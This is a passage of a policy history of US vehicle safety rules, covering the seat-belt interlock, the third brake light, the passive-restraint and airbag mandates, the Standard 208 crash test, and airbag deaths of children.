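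Congress heard from many of these drivers. Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* reported that the House voted 339 to 49 in 1974 to end the interlock requirement, along with the buzzer. By the end of the year, Congress had barred NHTSA from requiring an interlock or any buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. The agency instead required a dashboard light and a chime, each lasting four to eight seconds.

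The short reminder had almost no effect. The Transportation Research Board describes a trial with rental cars in Phoenix, in which 12.8 percent of drivers without a reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 13.1 percent of drivers with the new one. Another version worked better in the trial. Its light stayed on until the driver buckled up, and its sensor checked the order of events, as the interlock had. A later NHTSA survey, reported in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, found that 29.2 percent of people driving 1974 models wore belts, compared with 24.2 percent in 1975 models and 21.1 percent in 1976 models. Belt use had normally been higher in newer cars, so the old interlocks, though neglected, seem to have still increased belt use somewhat.

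Thirty years after the ban, the National Academies noted that NHTSA was still urging carmakers to install better reminders because it had no power to require them. Congress relaxed the law in 2012, allowing the agency to require longer warnings but still not an interlock. In January 2025 NHTSA issued a rule requiring longer belt warnings in the front seats and new ones in the back. Public attitudes may have softened less than the law. In the study that The Day reported, more than 80 percent of participants favored stronger reminders, while 32 percent favored an interlock on the ignition. About 80 percent found an interlock on the gearshift acceptable, perhaps because it would let them start the engine first.

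### The high brake light

Since September 1985 every new car sold in the United States has had a third brake light, centered at the back and mounted higher than the other two. NHTSA extended the requirement to light trucks in 1993. The idea is that drivers notice braking sooner if the signal is near their line of sight and cannot be mistaken for a turn signal or tail lamp. Drivers can sometimes also see the light on a car two ahead, through the windows of the car between them.

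This time NHTSA had tested the device thoroughly. Laboratory work in the 1970s showed that the lamp shortened reaction times, and trials in traffic followed. Taxis in Washington with the lamp had 54 percent fewer rear-end crashes in which the car in front was braking. A larger trial put the lamp on half of a fleet of 5,400 telephone company cars, which covered 55 million miles in a year. *Validation of the Reduction of Rear-End Collisions by a High-Mounted Auxiliary Stoplamp* (1981) gives the reduction as 53 percent. A third trial, with New York taxis, gave a similar result. The car in front is braking in about two-thirds of rear-end crashes, so the trials implied that the lamp would prevent roughly 35 percent of all rear-end crashes.

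The high brake light prevented about 4 percent of rear-end crashes. Kahane and Hertz (1998), in *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps in Passenger Cars*, used police reports from eight states to compare cars built just before and just after the requirement. They estimated a reduction of 4.3 percent for 1989 to 1995, with a confidence interval of 2.9 to 5.8 percent. Farmer (1996), in *Effectiveness estimates for center high-mounted stop lamps*, found a 5 percent reduction using insurance claims from 1986 to 1991. Because the two estimates use different data, their agreement makes a large error in either less likely.

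Earlier NHTSA evaluations had found reductions of 15 percent in the summer of 1986 and 11.3 percent in 1987. Part of the fall from the 35 percent found in the trials comes from changes in method. When Kahane and Hertz applied one method to every year, they got 5.1 percent for 1986, 8.5 for 1987, 7.2 for 1988 and 4.3 after that. The lamp did lose about half its effect after 1987, but how much it had lost before then is harder to tell, because the trials relied on crashes reported by the participants, and the police never hear of many small collisions.

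The decline most likely happened because drivers got used to the lamp. It stood out in the trials, when it was new and only a few thousand cars had it, but not once it was on millions of cars. No fleet trial could have measured this, however many miles the cars covered, because the lamp's effect depended on how many other cars had one.

The lamp was still worth its cost. It added $13.60 to the cost of a vehicle in 1994 dollars, or about $206 million a year across all new cars and light trucks. Kahane and Hertz calculated that once every vehicle had one, the lamps would prevent at least 194,000 crashes and 58,000 injuries a year and save $655 million in property damage and related costs. If savings rise in proportion to crashes prevented, the lamp would have covered its cost by preventing only 1.4 percent of rear-end crashes. Most of those crashes are minor, but they are so common that preventing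 a small percentage saves a lot of money. The lamp had little or no effect on deaths.

In its original 1983 forecast, NHTSA expected the lamp to prevent 33 percent of rear-end crashes and to cost at most $10.37 in 1994 dollars. It overestimated the effect about eightfold and underestimated the price. But it also made cautious assumptions about the number of crashes and the damage in each, and counted no benefit in rural areas. It predicted savings of $434 million a year. If that was in 1982 dollars, like the cost estimate, it comes to around $670 million in 1994 dollars, which is close to the later figure because the cautious assumptions happened to offset the overestimated effect.

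### When naming a device works

A rule that names a device is most likely to succeed when the technology is mature, cheap and able to work without the user's cooperation, and when there is some value in every car having the same device. The three cases support some of these conditions better than others.

The interlock failed mainly because it needed owners' cooperation. The technology was also immature, but far more owners had disabled or tricked their interlock than had ever seen it malfunction, so a perfectly reliable one would probably have met much the same resistance. In contrast, many owners of older cars paid to add the high brake light. Manufacturers had made or imported about 4 million kits for this by the middle of 1986, and owners had installed most of them. The brake light works without the owner's help, but it still depends on the attention of the driver behind, and it became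 less effective as that attention faded.

Low cost matters mainly because forecasts are poor. A $14 lamp could be far less effective than forecast and still be worth buying, but at $150 it would have cost more than three times the damage it prevented. The price of the hardware can also be misleading, since much of the interlock's burden was the nuisance of dealing with it every time the driver started the car.

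Uniform sealed-beam headlamps let drivers find a spare anywhere, though a standard bulb later provided the same benefit with less restriction on headlamp design. A brake light that looks the same on every car is easy to understand, but it probably became less noticeable as it spread. The interlock gained nothing from uniformity, since having the same system in other cars didn't make any driver safer.

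Technological maturity is a hard test to use when deciding whether to mandate a device. It would have ruled out the interlock in 1973 and antilock brakes on trucks two years later. But the sealed beam was a sound design in 1940, and a regulator could not have known from the design when a better one would arrive. Since a regulator cannot count on revising a rule quickly, it does less harm by specifying only the smallest part that serves the purpose, which for a driver with a dead headlamp was the bulb.

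## The passive-restraint rule and the choice between belts and airbags

For most of two decades, NHTSA tried to protect people who did not wear seat belts while letting carmakers choose how. The government struggled to keep this passive restraint requirement, part of Standard 208, in force. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* (1983), Justice White counted about 60 rulemaking notices that imposed, amended, withdrew, reimposed and again withdrew it.

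### From airbags to belts

When the Department of Transportation proposed passive restraints in 1969, people took the phrase to mean airbags. An airbag is a cushion folded into the steering column or dashboard that inflates when a sensor detects a severe enough deceleration, then quickly deflates. The 1970 rule allowed other devices, but none that could comply existed yet. In 1971 NHTSA noted that some engineers had found ways to make a seat belt wrap itself around the occupant, and it added provisions for these automatic belts. The agency required an emergency release that loosened the belt without separating it, so that nobody could take the belt off and leave it off.

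That safeguard disappeared in 1974. A carmaker asked to use an ordinary buckle as the emergency release, and NHTSA agreed in April, on condition that an interlock and a buzzer prompted people to refasten the belt. Congress banned both devices later that year, after the public revolt against the interlock. NHTSA then dropped the interlock and buzzer requirement but still allowed the buckle, so a maker could satisfy the rule with an automatic belt that the owner could unfasten once and never use again.

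After the Sixth Circuit rejected the test dummy in 1972, the department postponed the August 1975 deadline by a year. In December 1976 Transportation Secretary William Coleman suspended the requirement altogether. He accepted that passive restraints were feasible and affordable but expected widespread public resistance, and proposed a demonstration with up to 500,000 cars instead. Nobody had good evidence about demand. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), a history of airbag regulation, reports that General Motors had sold barely 10,000 cars with airbags in the 1974 to 1976 model years, and that neither the company nor NHTSA had seriously promoted them. Albaum, who sat on the board of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and was an officer of a car insurer that campaigned for airbags, says the book is not neutral.

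Coleman's successor, Brock Adams, dropped the demonstration within months and issued a new rule in 1977 that required passive restraints in large cars from the 1982 model year and in all cars by 1984. A 1974 law let Congress veto any restraint standard that a maker could meet without seat belts. Congress let this one stand, and a federal appeals court upheld it. NHTSA estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. It expected makers to put airbags in 60 percent of new cars and automatic belts in the other 40 percent.

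By 1981 carmakers were planning to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of new cars, most of which would be easy to detach. Albaum attributes the choice to cost, because automatic belts were cheaper and simpler to engineer than airbags and an oil crisis had left the industry short of money. The rule gave no extra credit for a better device, so a carmaker that fitted airbags would have spent more for the same legal result.

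The Reagan administration reopened the rule in February 1981, citing the industry's difficulties, and NHTSA rescinded it that October. The agency still believed that airbags worked and that belts protected people who wore them. But it objected that owners could detach the automatic belts, and that reattaching one took the same deliberate effort as buckling an ordinary belt, which most people would not do. NHTSA said it could not reliably predict even a 5-percentage-point rise in belt use, and the rule would cost about $1 billion. It also feared that drivers who had paid for useless belts would turn against later safety rules.

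### What the Supreme Court decided

The car insurer State Farm and an association of insurers challenged the rescission, and a federal appeals court ruled for them in 1982. Nader celebrated the result in a column, *Small Questions*, which quotes the judges' description of NHTSA's case as "Orwellian reasoning". In June 1983 the Supreme Court rejected some of the appeals court's analysis but agreed that the rescission was unlawful. It held that an agency must justify withdrawing a safety standard as carefully as issuing one, by examining the evidence and showing how it led to the agency's choice.

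All nine justices found that NHTSA had failed to justify its decision not to require airbags. The standard allowed either airbags or automatic belts, and NHTSA had concluded that detachable automatic belts might do little good. Justice White reasoned that this conclusion justified at most removing detachable belts from the permitted devices, since NHTSA still described airbags as effective. But NHTSA had abandoned the whole requirement, and its explanation contained "not one sentence" about requiring airbags alone.

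Lawyers for the industry and the government gave the Court reasons why an airbags-only rule might be a bad idea, including small cars and public hostility. The Court refused to consider these reasons because NHTSA had not given them when it made the decision. It held that NHTSA could not drop the standard without considering airbags, which were already "a technological alternative within the ambit of the existing Standard". The Court did not order the agency to require airbags, and it did not say that an agency must study every alternative anyone could imagine.

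NHTSA had also given too little thought to continuous automatic belts, which cannot be detached but have enough slack for the occupant to get out. The agency had dismissed this design, along with the interlock, as a way of compelling use that might make people afraid of being trapped. But it had approved such a belt for General Motors in 1978, after the company assured it that people could get out just as safely. The car also starts whether or not anyone is wearing the belt, so the Court saw no reason to assume that drivers would hate it as they had hated the interlock.

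The justices split five to four over detachable belts. Volkswagen had sold about 350,000 Rabbits with automatic belts, and NHTSA found that 84 percent of their drivers used them, compared with 34 percent in Rabbits with manual belts. The agency discounted this result because the cars also had an interlock and their buyers were unusual in having chosen automatic belts. General Motors had removed the interlock from its 1980 Chevettes, and belt use was still 70 percent with automatic belts, compared with 31 percent with manual ones. But those buyers had also chosen the automatic belts.

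The majority let NHTSA discount these studies but faulted it for overlooking the effect of inertia on belt use. An automatic belt, unlike a manual one, protects a forgetful occupant until someone detaches it. The many people who wore belts only some of the time seemed likely to leave an automatic one connected. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the dissenters, thought NHTSA had explained itself well enough on this point. He added that a newly elected administration may reasonably weigh the same costs and benefits differently from the last one.

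The decision is hard to reconcile with the Safety Act's preference for performance standards. According to Albaum, Raymond Peck, who ran NHTSA when it rescinded the rule, thought the Act did not let the agency require airbags by name. The Court did not discuss this problem when it told NHTSA to consider such a requirement. Albaum points out that the same demands could have been put in performance terms. For example, NHTSA could have required protection that still worked after an owner had unbuckled every belt in the car, a standard only airbags would have met.

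### The rule with an escape clause

Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued the next version in July 1984, after what a brief by the U.S. Department of Justice calls "nearly 15 years of analysis, rulemaking, and litigation". Carmakers had to fit passive restraints to 10 percent of their 1987 cars, 25 percent of their 1988 cars, 40 percent of their 1989 cars and every car built from September 1989. They could still choose between airbags and automatic belts, including detachable ones. But the requirement would lapse if, by April 1989, states with a large enough share of the population had passed seat belt laws that met federal conditions.

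In 1983, no state required adults to wear seat belts. Carmakers now had a strong reason to campaign for such laws, and 42 states had one by May 1992. Insurers and consumer groups also wanted belt laws, but they wanted to keep the passive restraint requirement too, so they worked to prevent the new laws from meeting the federal conditions. Most of the laws did not meet them. Many let police ticket an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else, which made the laws less effective. By April 1989, too few people were covered by qualifying laws, so the requirement stood.

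In NHTSA's survey of 19 cities, 14 percent of drivers wore belts in 1984 and 51 percent in 1991. NHTSA's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Occupant Protection* (1992) calculates that 48 percent would have worn belts in 1991 if every car had still had manual ones. Automatic belts therefore added only about 3 points, because only about 12 percent of cars on the road had them. The other 34 points came from the state laws and a growing willingness to buckle up. The escape clause seems to have increased belt use more than the devices did, although it never took effect. Canada reached 92 percent by 1994 by enforcing its belt laws, without relying on automatic belts.

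### Belts that complied

Carmakers sold four main types of automatic belt. In some cars, an electric motor drew a shoulder belt along the door frame and across the occupant when the driver turned on the ignition. Occupants could unbuckle some of these motorized belts but could only loosen others. In other cars, the belt was anchored to the door and settled over the occupant as the door closed. Most door-mounted systems combined a lap and a shoulder belt, but some had only a shoulder belt.

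Two estimates compare the death rate with each system to the rate in cars with manual belts worn as rarely as in 1983. NHTSA published the first in 1992. Kahane (1994) gave the second in *Fatality Reduction by Automatic Occupant Protection in the United States*, using two more years of crash data.

| System | Drivers wearing the shoulder belt, 1991 | Reduction in deaths, NHTSA (1992) | Reduction in deaths, Kahane (1994) |
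|---|---|---|---|
| Manual belts only | 56% | 10% | 14% |
| Driver airbag with manual belts | 57% | 23% | 23% |
| Motorized shoulder belt, no disconnect | 97% | 16% | 19% |
| Motorized shoulder belt with disconnect | 91% | 7% (not significant) | 13% |
| Door-mounted lap and shoulder belt | 64% | 10% | 14% |
| Door-mounted shoulder belt | 74% | 8% (not significant) | 11% |

The first row gives the baseline for judging the rule. If makers had changed nothing, about 90 deaths would have occurred at the 1991 rate of belt use for every 100 at the 1983 rate, because more people were wearing manual belts. The figure was 77 with airbags added and 84 with motorized belts that could not be disconnected. For the other three systems it was between 90 and 93, so on these estimates they were no better than the manual belts they replaced.

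The estimates are imprecise. NHTSA estimated that airbags reduced deaths by 13 to 33 percent, while its range for motorized belts with a disconnect ran from a 6 percent increase in deaths to a 20 percent reduction. The agency warned that it could not yet rank the systems. Its airbag result is fairly solid, however, because three methods roughly agreed. One method compared drivers with front passengers, since most early airbag cars had a bag only for the driver. In cars with manual belts, drivers and front passengers died in almost equal numbers. In cars with a driver airbag, 263 drivers and 304 front passengers died. That difference could have been chance, but a comparison of frontal with other crashes gave a similar and statistically significant result. In Kahane's larger sample, only airbags and motorized belts without a disconnect did better than manual belts.

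The weaker belts complied because the crash test measured the forces on a dummy whose belt was in place, not whether drivers would leave the belt connected. In 1991, 64 percent of drivers with door-mounted lap and shoulder belts were wearing them, only 8 points more than in similar cars with manual belts. In its 1981 decision, NHTSA had doubted that it could count on an increase of even 5 points, and the appeals court put the increase needed to justify the rule's cost at 13. State laws had raised the use of manual belts by 1991, so the comparison is not quite fair to the critics of the rescission. But NHTSA's worry that drivers would disconnect the belts was reasonable, even though it acted unlawfully in rescinding the rule.

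Motorized belts had a different weakness. Almost everyone wore the shoulder belt, but the lap belt was separate and had to be fastened by hand, and only 29 percent of drivers in a North Carolina survey had fastened it. Without a lap belt, people are more likely to be thrown from the car in a rollover. Some cars from the 1987 to 1989 model years had no lap belt, only padding in front of the knees, and still met the standard. Even so, among people in fatal crashes, those with motorized belts that could not be disconnected were less likely to be thrown out than those with manual belts, which many people left unfastened.

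### How airbags overtook belts

In the 1987 model year, about nine in ten cars with passive restraints had automatic belts. By 1991 driver airbags were more common than any single type of automatic belt, and in the 1994 model year 91 percent of passenger car models had airbags.

This happened partly because NHTSA had quietly made the rule favor airbags. A maker that fitted an airbag for the driver could give the front passenger an ordinary manual belt, and in 1987, at Ford's request, the agency extended this concession to September 1993. Without it, makers that chose driver airbags would also have had to develop either an airbag or an automatic belt for the passenger. The Department of Transportation announced the extension as a way to get "more airbags sooner". NHTSA meanwhile maintained that it favored no device and that consumers would decide which prevailed.

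At first, few consumers bought airbags at the prices offered. By February 1987 Ford had sold only 455 Tempos and 294 Topazes with them, and that May it cut the price from $815 to $295. In a 1986 survey, most people had heard of airbags, but only a third would pay roughly what the government thought they cost. In May 1988 Chrysler announced that it would make driver airbags standard equipment, although its chief executive, Lee Iacocca, had fought them for years. In March 1990 two Chrysler LeBarons collided head-on in Culpeper, Virginia, and both drivers walked away, though only one had been wearing a belt. Chrysler built a television campaign around the crash. A Ford executive told Albaum that news stories like the one about Culpeper did more to create demand than anything the companies did to sell airbags.

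### Did the open rule cost lives?

The legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst argue in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* that deferring to the industry's priorities and timetable "may well have cost lives", and they cite airbags as the clearest case. Albaum writes that airbags became feasible in the mid-1970s but came into wide use only in the early 1990s, and blames the delay on opposition from American carmakers. On this reading, NHTSA should have required airbags as soon as they worked.

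But much of the delay had little to do with letting manufacturers choose the device. The 1970 rule was an airbag rule in practice, and it stalled because the test dummy was badly specified. Coleman suspended the requirement because he expected public resistance, which a rule naming airbags would hardly have reduced. Such a rule would also have been easier for Congress to block. In 1979 the House voted overwhelmingly to deny NHTSA money for any restraint standard that did not let buyers choose manual belts.

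Letting manufacturers choose the device did harm in two ways. First, it allowed them to plan for detachable belts, and NHTSA used those plans to argue for rescinding the rule in 1981. Second, it let them sell about 14 million cars from the 1987 to 1991 model years with the three types of automatic belt that did no better than manual ones. NHTSA estimated that the early airbag cars would have had about 108 driver deaths per million cars a year without their airbags. If that rate also held for these 14 million cars, and airbags would have cut it by 10 to 14 percent, then installing belts instead of airbags led to roughly 150 to 220 more driver deaths a year while all those cars were on the road. This estimate is probably low, because the early airbag cars were larger and had older drivers than most.

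The loss is real but far smaller than the official forecasts implied. In 1980 NHTSA expected passive restraints to save 9,000 lives a year once every car had them. By January 2004 it credited airbags with saving about 14,000 people in total, though many cars lacked them for much of that time. Airbags were less effective than their supporters had hoped, and more people had started wearing belts, which left fewer deaths for airbags to prevent.

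Albaum also supports a more favorable view of regulation, in which it kept airbags from disappearing until buyers wanted them. Airbag suppliers were in business largely because they expected a federal standard, and Albaum thinks airbags would probably have vanished in the early 1980s without government support. Even Peck, after rescinding the rule, used federal contracts and persuasion to keep the suppliers in business. But a rule that let carmakers choose the device would not have been enough alone, since they would have met it almost entirely with automatic belts. Airbags survived because of the contracts and the concession for driver airbags, both of which favored airbags specifically.

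In a 1995 paper, as Albaum describes it, the economists Mannering and Winston argued that consumer demand had spread airbags, that makers had been right to introduce them gradually, and that the episode cast doubt on the value of car safety regulation in general. Albaum replies that they ignore the 1980s, when regulation preserved a device that few people would buy. Evidence from Europe partly supports both sides. Airbags spread there in the 1990s without any rule requiring them, so buyers who know that a device works will pay for it. But European demand followed reports from America, where regulation had helped to put the first large numbers of airbags on the road. Albaum's argument is stronger for the 1980s, while Mannering and Winston's account fits the years after 1990.

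NHTSA could have avoided much of the trouble with a smaller change to the rule. It could have kept the choice between belts and airbags but banned belts that detached, restoring the condition it had set in 1971. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety petitioned for this in February 1989, and the agency granted the petition that August but apparently never acted on it. A ban would have made belts a more expensive way to comply and made airbags more attractive without requiring them.

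### Congress names the airbag

In March 1991 NHTSA extended the passive restraint requirement to light trucks and vans, and again allowed detachable belts. Four senators had already introduced a bill to require airbags instead, which they considered clearly superior. The carmakers' association accepted the aim but objected to a law that named a technology. It also asked for more time, which it got. President George H. W. Bush signed the airbag requirement into law that December as part of a large transportation act. Every car built after September 1, 1997 had to have airbags for the driver and front passenger as well as manual lap and shoulder belts, and light trucks had to meet the same requirement a year later.

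For cars, the law mostly required what makers were already doing. By 1995 almost all new cars had airbags, and 90 percent had them for both the driver and the front passenger. The law mattered more for light trucks, since only 18 percent of new ones had a passenger airbag that year. It also ended the choice of device, so a maker that developed something better than the airbag would still have to install airbags too.

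Albaum concludes from this history that nobody can prove performance standards are always better for safety than design standards, and that whether a standard should dictate one design depends on the circumstances. The evidence for driver airbags supports this view. By 1991, statistical studies and experience with several million cars suggested that they were better than the alternatives, and a legislature is unlikely to get much better evidence for mandating a specific device. There was much less evidence for passenger airbags. When Congress voted, only about 240,000 of the new cars registered since 1986 had them, too few to show that the bags could kill children.

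## How a crash test works, and how one shaped the airbags that killed

*An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags* (Kahane, 2006) cites laboratory simulations from the 1970s in which an inflating airbag was dangerous to anyone very close to it, including children. Yet in the early 1990s a carmaker could certify a passenger airbag without firing one near a child dummy, because the frontal crash test in Standard 208 used only dummies of average-sized men. Airbags that passed the test protected such men well but killed some of the smaller people who sat closer to the airbag.

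### The frontal test, step by step

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 208; Occupant crash protection* (2016) limits the "forces and accelerations measured on anthropomorphic dummies" in order to reduce deaths and injuries. NHTSA's *Laboratory Test Procedure for FMVSS 208, Occupant Crash Protection* (2005) describes how the agency's contractors take those measurements.

The barrier is rigid and fixed in place, so the front of the car must absorb the energy by crumpling. The car hits it head-on or, in some tests, at an angle of up to 30 degrees. With belted dummies in the front seats, the car can hit the barrier at any speed up to 30 mph, or up to 35 mph if the dummies represent average-sized men. With unbelted dummies, the speed is between 20 and 25 mph.

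The standard now uses two adult dummies, one representing a man of average size and the other a woman at the 5th percentile, who is smaller than about 95 percent of women. For the smaller dummy, the laboratory slides the seat all the way forward. Carmakers objected that small women rarely sit there, and warned that testing in that position might lead to smaller, less protective bags. Safety groups answered that some people do sit there and that a test should cover the worst case, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000).

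Sensors in each dummy record the acceleration of the head and chest, the compression of the chest, the forces and bending in the neck, and the load along each thigh. Recording continues for 300 milliseconds after the car touches the barrier. Engineers calculate a few injury criteria from the data, and the car passes only if every one is within its limit.

The head injury criterion turns the whole record of the head's acceleration into one number:

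$$\text{HIC} = \max_{t_1,\,t_2}\ (t_2-t_1)\left[\frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2} a(t)\,dt\right]^{2.5}$$

Here *a* is the acceleration in g (multiples of gravity) and the times are in seconds. A computer tries every interval up to 15 milliseconds long, multiplies its length by the average acceleration raised to the power 2.5, and keeps the highest result. A head that decelerates at a steady 60 g for 15 milliseconds scores 0.015 × 60^2.5, or about 418. Because of the exponent, raising the deceleration by a quarter, to 75 g, raises the score by three-quarters, to about 731, which exceeds the current limit of 700.

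The same exponent explains why a cushion helps so much. Sixty g for 15 milliseconds slows the head by about 20 mph. If an airbag spreads that change over 30 milliseconds, the acceleration halves to 30 g and the score drops from 418 to 74.

An older version of the criterion allowed intervals of up to 36 milliseconds and set the limit at 1,000. A crash can pass one version and fail the other. The 75 g blow scores 731 on both, so it fails the new limit but would have passed the old one. A steady 60 g for 36 milliseconds scores 1,004 on the old version and fails, but scores only 418 on the new one and passes. The change made the test stricter on short, hard blows and more lenient on long ones.

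The neck has a combined score as well. Engineers divide the force along the neck by one critical value and the bending moment by another, then add the two fractions. The sum may not exceed 1. The critical values depend on the size of the dummy, so a tension of 2,000 newtons combined with a backward bending moment of 50 newton-meters passes on the average male dummy, with a score of about 0.66, but fails on the small female dummy, with a score of about 1.21.

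| Dummy | Head injury criterion | Neck tension | Chest deceleration | Chest compression | Thigh load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average man | 700 | 4,170 N | 60 g | 63 mm | 10,000 N |
| Small woman | 700 | 2,620 N | 60 g | 52 mm | 6,805 N |
| Six-year-old | 700 | 1,490 N | 60 g | 40 mm | no limit |
| Three-year-old | 570 | 1,130 N | 55 g | 34 mm | no limit |
| One-year-old | 390 | 780 N | 50 g | no limit | no limit |

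The adult limits in the table apply to crash tests. The children's limits apply to a test in which a laboratory fires the airbag at a dummy in a stationary car. This test did not exist when the first passenger airbags went on sale.

### Thirty miles an hour without a belt

Until 1997 the unbelted test ran at 30 mph, with average-sized male dummies in both front seats. Cars also had to pass with the dummies belted, but the airbag had to do more in the unbelted test, where it stopped the dummy's chest with little help. Giving priority to unbelted occupants made sense in the early 1980s, when few people wore belts and most of those who died in crashes were unbelted.

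When a car hits a barrier at 30 mph, the bumper stops at once, but the passenger compartment keeps moving at nearly full speed for about 50 milliseconds, and the people inside stay in their seats. The compartment then stops over the next 50 to 75 milliseconds, while anyone without a belt keeps moving forward. The airbag has less than 50 milliseconds to burst through its cover and fill. It must then release gas through its vents at the right rate as the person sinks into it.

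Filling a large bag that quickly takes high pressure at the start. Smaller cars, which became more common after 1973, probably made the problem worse. They have less structure to crumple, so they stop more abruptly and the bag has to be full even sooner.

A person sitting normally hits the airbag after it has filled, but someone within two or three inches of the cover is hit while the bag is still inflating, when its force is greatest. The cover can strike the person as it flies open, or the bag can mold itself around the head and chest and then snap into its full shape. Infants in rear-facing seats were always that close. Older children slid forward when the driver braked, especially if they were unbelted, and short drivers sat close to the wheel to reach the pedals.

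NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009) includes a seven-week-old girl who died in a Dodge Caravan in Florida in October 1996, in a crash that changed the van's speed by only 12 mph. Investigators found that her rear-facing seat was fastened correctly. But of the 183 children whom passenger airbags killed, 138 were unrestrained or improperly restrained.

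| Year of crash | Infants in rear-facing seats | Other children | Drivers | Adult passengers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1991 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1992 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1993 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 1994 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 13 |
| 1995 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| 1996 | 6 | 19 | 7 | 2 | 34 |
| 1997 | 4 | 27 | 17 | 4 | 52 |
| 1998 | 5 | 27 | 14 | 2 | 48 |
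| 1999 | 3 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 24 |
| 2000 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20 |
| 2001 | 2 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 19 |
| 2002 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| 2003 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| 2004 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| 2005 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 2006 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| 2007 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2008 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **29** | **162** | **92** | **13** | **296** |

NHTSA confirmed a death as caused by an airbag only if investigators traced the fatal injury to the airbag and judged the crash otherwise survivable, with a velocity change below 25 mph. The count therefore omits anyone an airbag may have killed in a faster crash.

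NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 28,244 people by the start of 2009, or about 95 for each confirmed airbag death. But the benefits and the harm fell on different groups. Kahane examined frontal crashes from 1990 to 2003 in cars with the early bags. Of the 351 front-seat passengers aged 12 and under who died, 146 were killed by airbags in otherwise survivable crashes, compared with 78 of the 29,361 drivers who died. Even among unbelted women over 70 who were no taller than 5 feet 3 inches, the most vulnerable group of drivers, the share was about 4 percent. For children up to about age 10, the early bags increased the overall risk of death.

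The numbers would have grown as airbags spread. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (1998) projected that if every vehicle had the early airbags and nobody changed their behavior, the airbags would save 3,215 people a year and kill 214, including 162 infants and children.

### What the test required and what it allowed

NHTSA denied that its standard had caused the deaths. In the 1998 proposal, it pointed out that automakers had always been free to install bags that inflated less forcefully in milder crashes. General Motors had put two-stage inflators in the passenger airbags it sold in the 1970s. Mercedes-Benz was selling a passenger airbag that fired at 12 mph if the passenger was unbelted and 18 mph if belted. Most other automakers had chosen bags that inflated with the same force in every crash.

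Carmakers blamed the test. In 1995 a Ford engineer, Dr. Prasad, told NHTSA that with foreseeable technology it would be very difficult or impossible to make airbags less aggressive and still pass the 30 mph unbelted test. Later results cast doubt on this. NHTSA ran 1998 and 1999 model-year cars, whose makers had weakened the airbags, through the old test, which the cars no longer had to pass. Of the 26 dummies, 24 stayed within the limits, one exceeded the limit for chest deceleration, and another exceeded the limit for thigh load.

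As with truck brakes, however, makers needed to pass with a margin, because production vehicles vary. A violent airbag was a simple way to get that margin, though the old test did not require one, and Standard 208 had no requirement that such an airbag would have failed. Makers could have chosen better designs, and NHTSA could have tested for the danger.

European carmakers generally fitted smaller airbags than American carmakers did, designed to supplement a seat belt, because the European frontal test used belted dummies. But Europeans were more likely to wear belts, so a lower death toll there would not show how much the size of the bag mattered. When NHTSA was considering weaker bags, it cited the Holden Commodore, an Australian car whose original airbags performed much like the ones proposed for the United States. Belted people had lower rates of serious injury in Commodores with airbags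 than in those without. The data were limited, and they could not show how such a bag would protect someone without a belt, which was the main worry in the United States.

### Warnings, switches and weaker bags

NHTSA had warned parents about rear-facing child seats in 1991 and later required warning labels. In 1996 it joined carmakers, insurers and safety groups in a much larger campaign to move children to the back seat. That year 78 percent of parents thought it safe for a child of eight or younger to ride in front of an airbag, according to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations*, a review of the episode. By 2002 only 18 percent did. Crash records from three states show that parents acted on the advice, at least for young children. The share of children under four riding in front fell from 26 percent in 1995 to 8 percent in 2001, while the share among those aged 8 to 12 fell only from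 39 to 35 percent.

Some pickup trucks had no back seat, so NHTSA let makers install a switch for the passenger airbag. In a 2000 survey, drivers had left the airbag on for 26 percent of passengers aged one to six and turned it off for 56 percent of those aged 70 or over, whom it would have protected. The switch helped, but like the seat-belt interlock, it depended on people using it as intended.

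Weakening the bags quickly required a change to the test. Ford suggested lowering the speed of the unbelted test to 25 mph. NHTSA considered keeping it at 30 mph but letting the dummy's chest reach 80 g. The carmakers' association asked for a sled test instead of a crash, and in March 1997 NHTSA allowed it as an option. The sled test also ran at 30 mph, but it spread the deceleration over 125 milliseconds, roughly like a large 1970s car hitting a barrier. This was so gentle that NHTSA worried some cars would pass without their airbags inflating, so it added neck injury limits that a car was very unlikely to meet unless the bag inflated.

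Makers used the sled test to certify about 99 percent of vehicles sold at the start of the 1999 model year. Most had removed some of the propellant or stored gas from their inflators. On average, peak pressure fell by 13 percent, and pressure rose 24 percent more slowly in drivers' bags and 18 percent more slowly in passengers' bags. Makers had also been moving bags farther from people and adding straps to limit how far the bags extend, but most of those changes came gradually.

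Kahane measured the effect using crash data up to 2004. From 1998 to 2003, airbags killed children in low-speed crashes at a rate of 353 per billion vehicle-years in cars with the early bags and 62 in cars certified on the sled. That is a reduction of 83 percent; NHTSA had expected about 44 percent. Both rates cover the same years, so children moving to the back seat should not explain the difference. In cars with the early bags, the rate had been 887 before 1998, and changes in behavior probably account for much of the 60 percent drop to 353.

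The weaker bags also reduced total deaths of front-seat children in frontal crashes by 45 percent, with confidence bounds of 30 and 56 percent. Total deaths are a better measure than airbag deaths alone because they include any deaths that stronger bags would have prevented.

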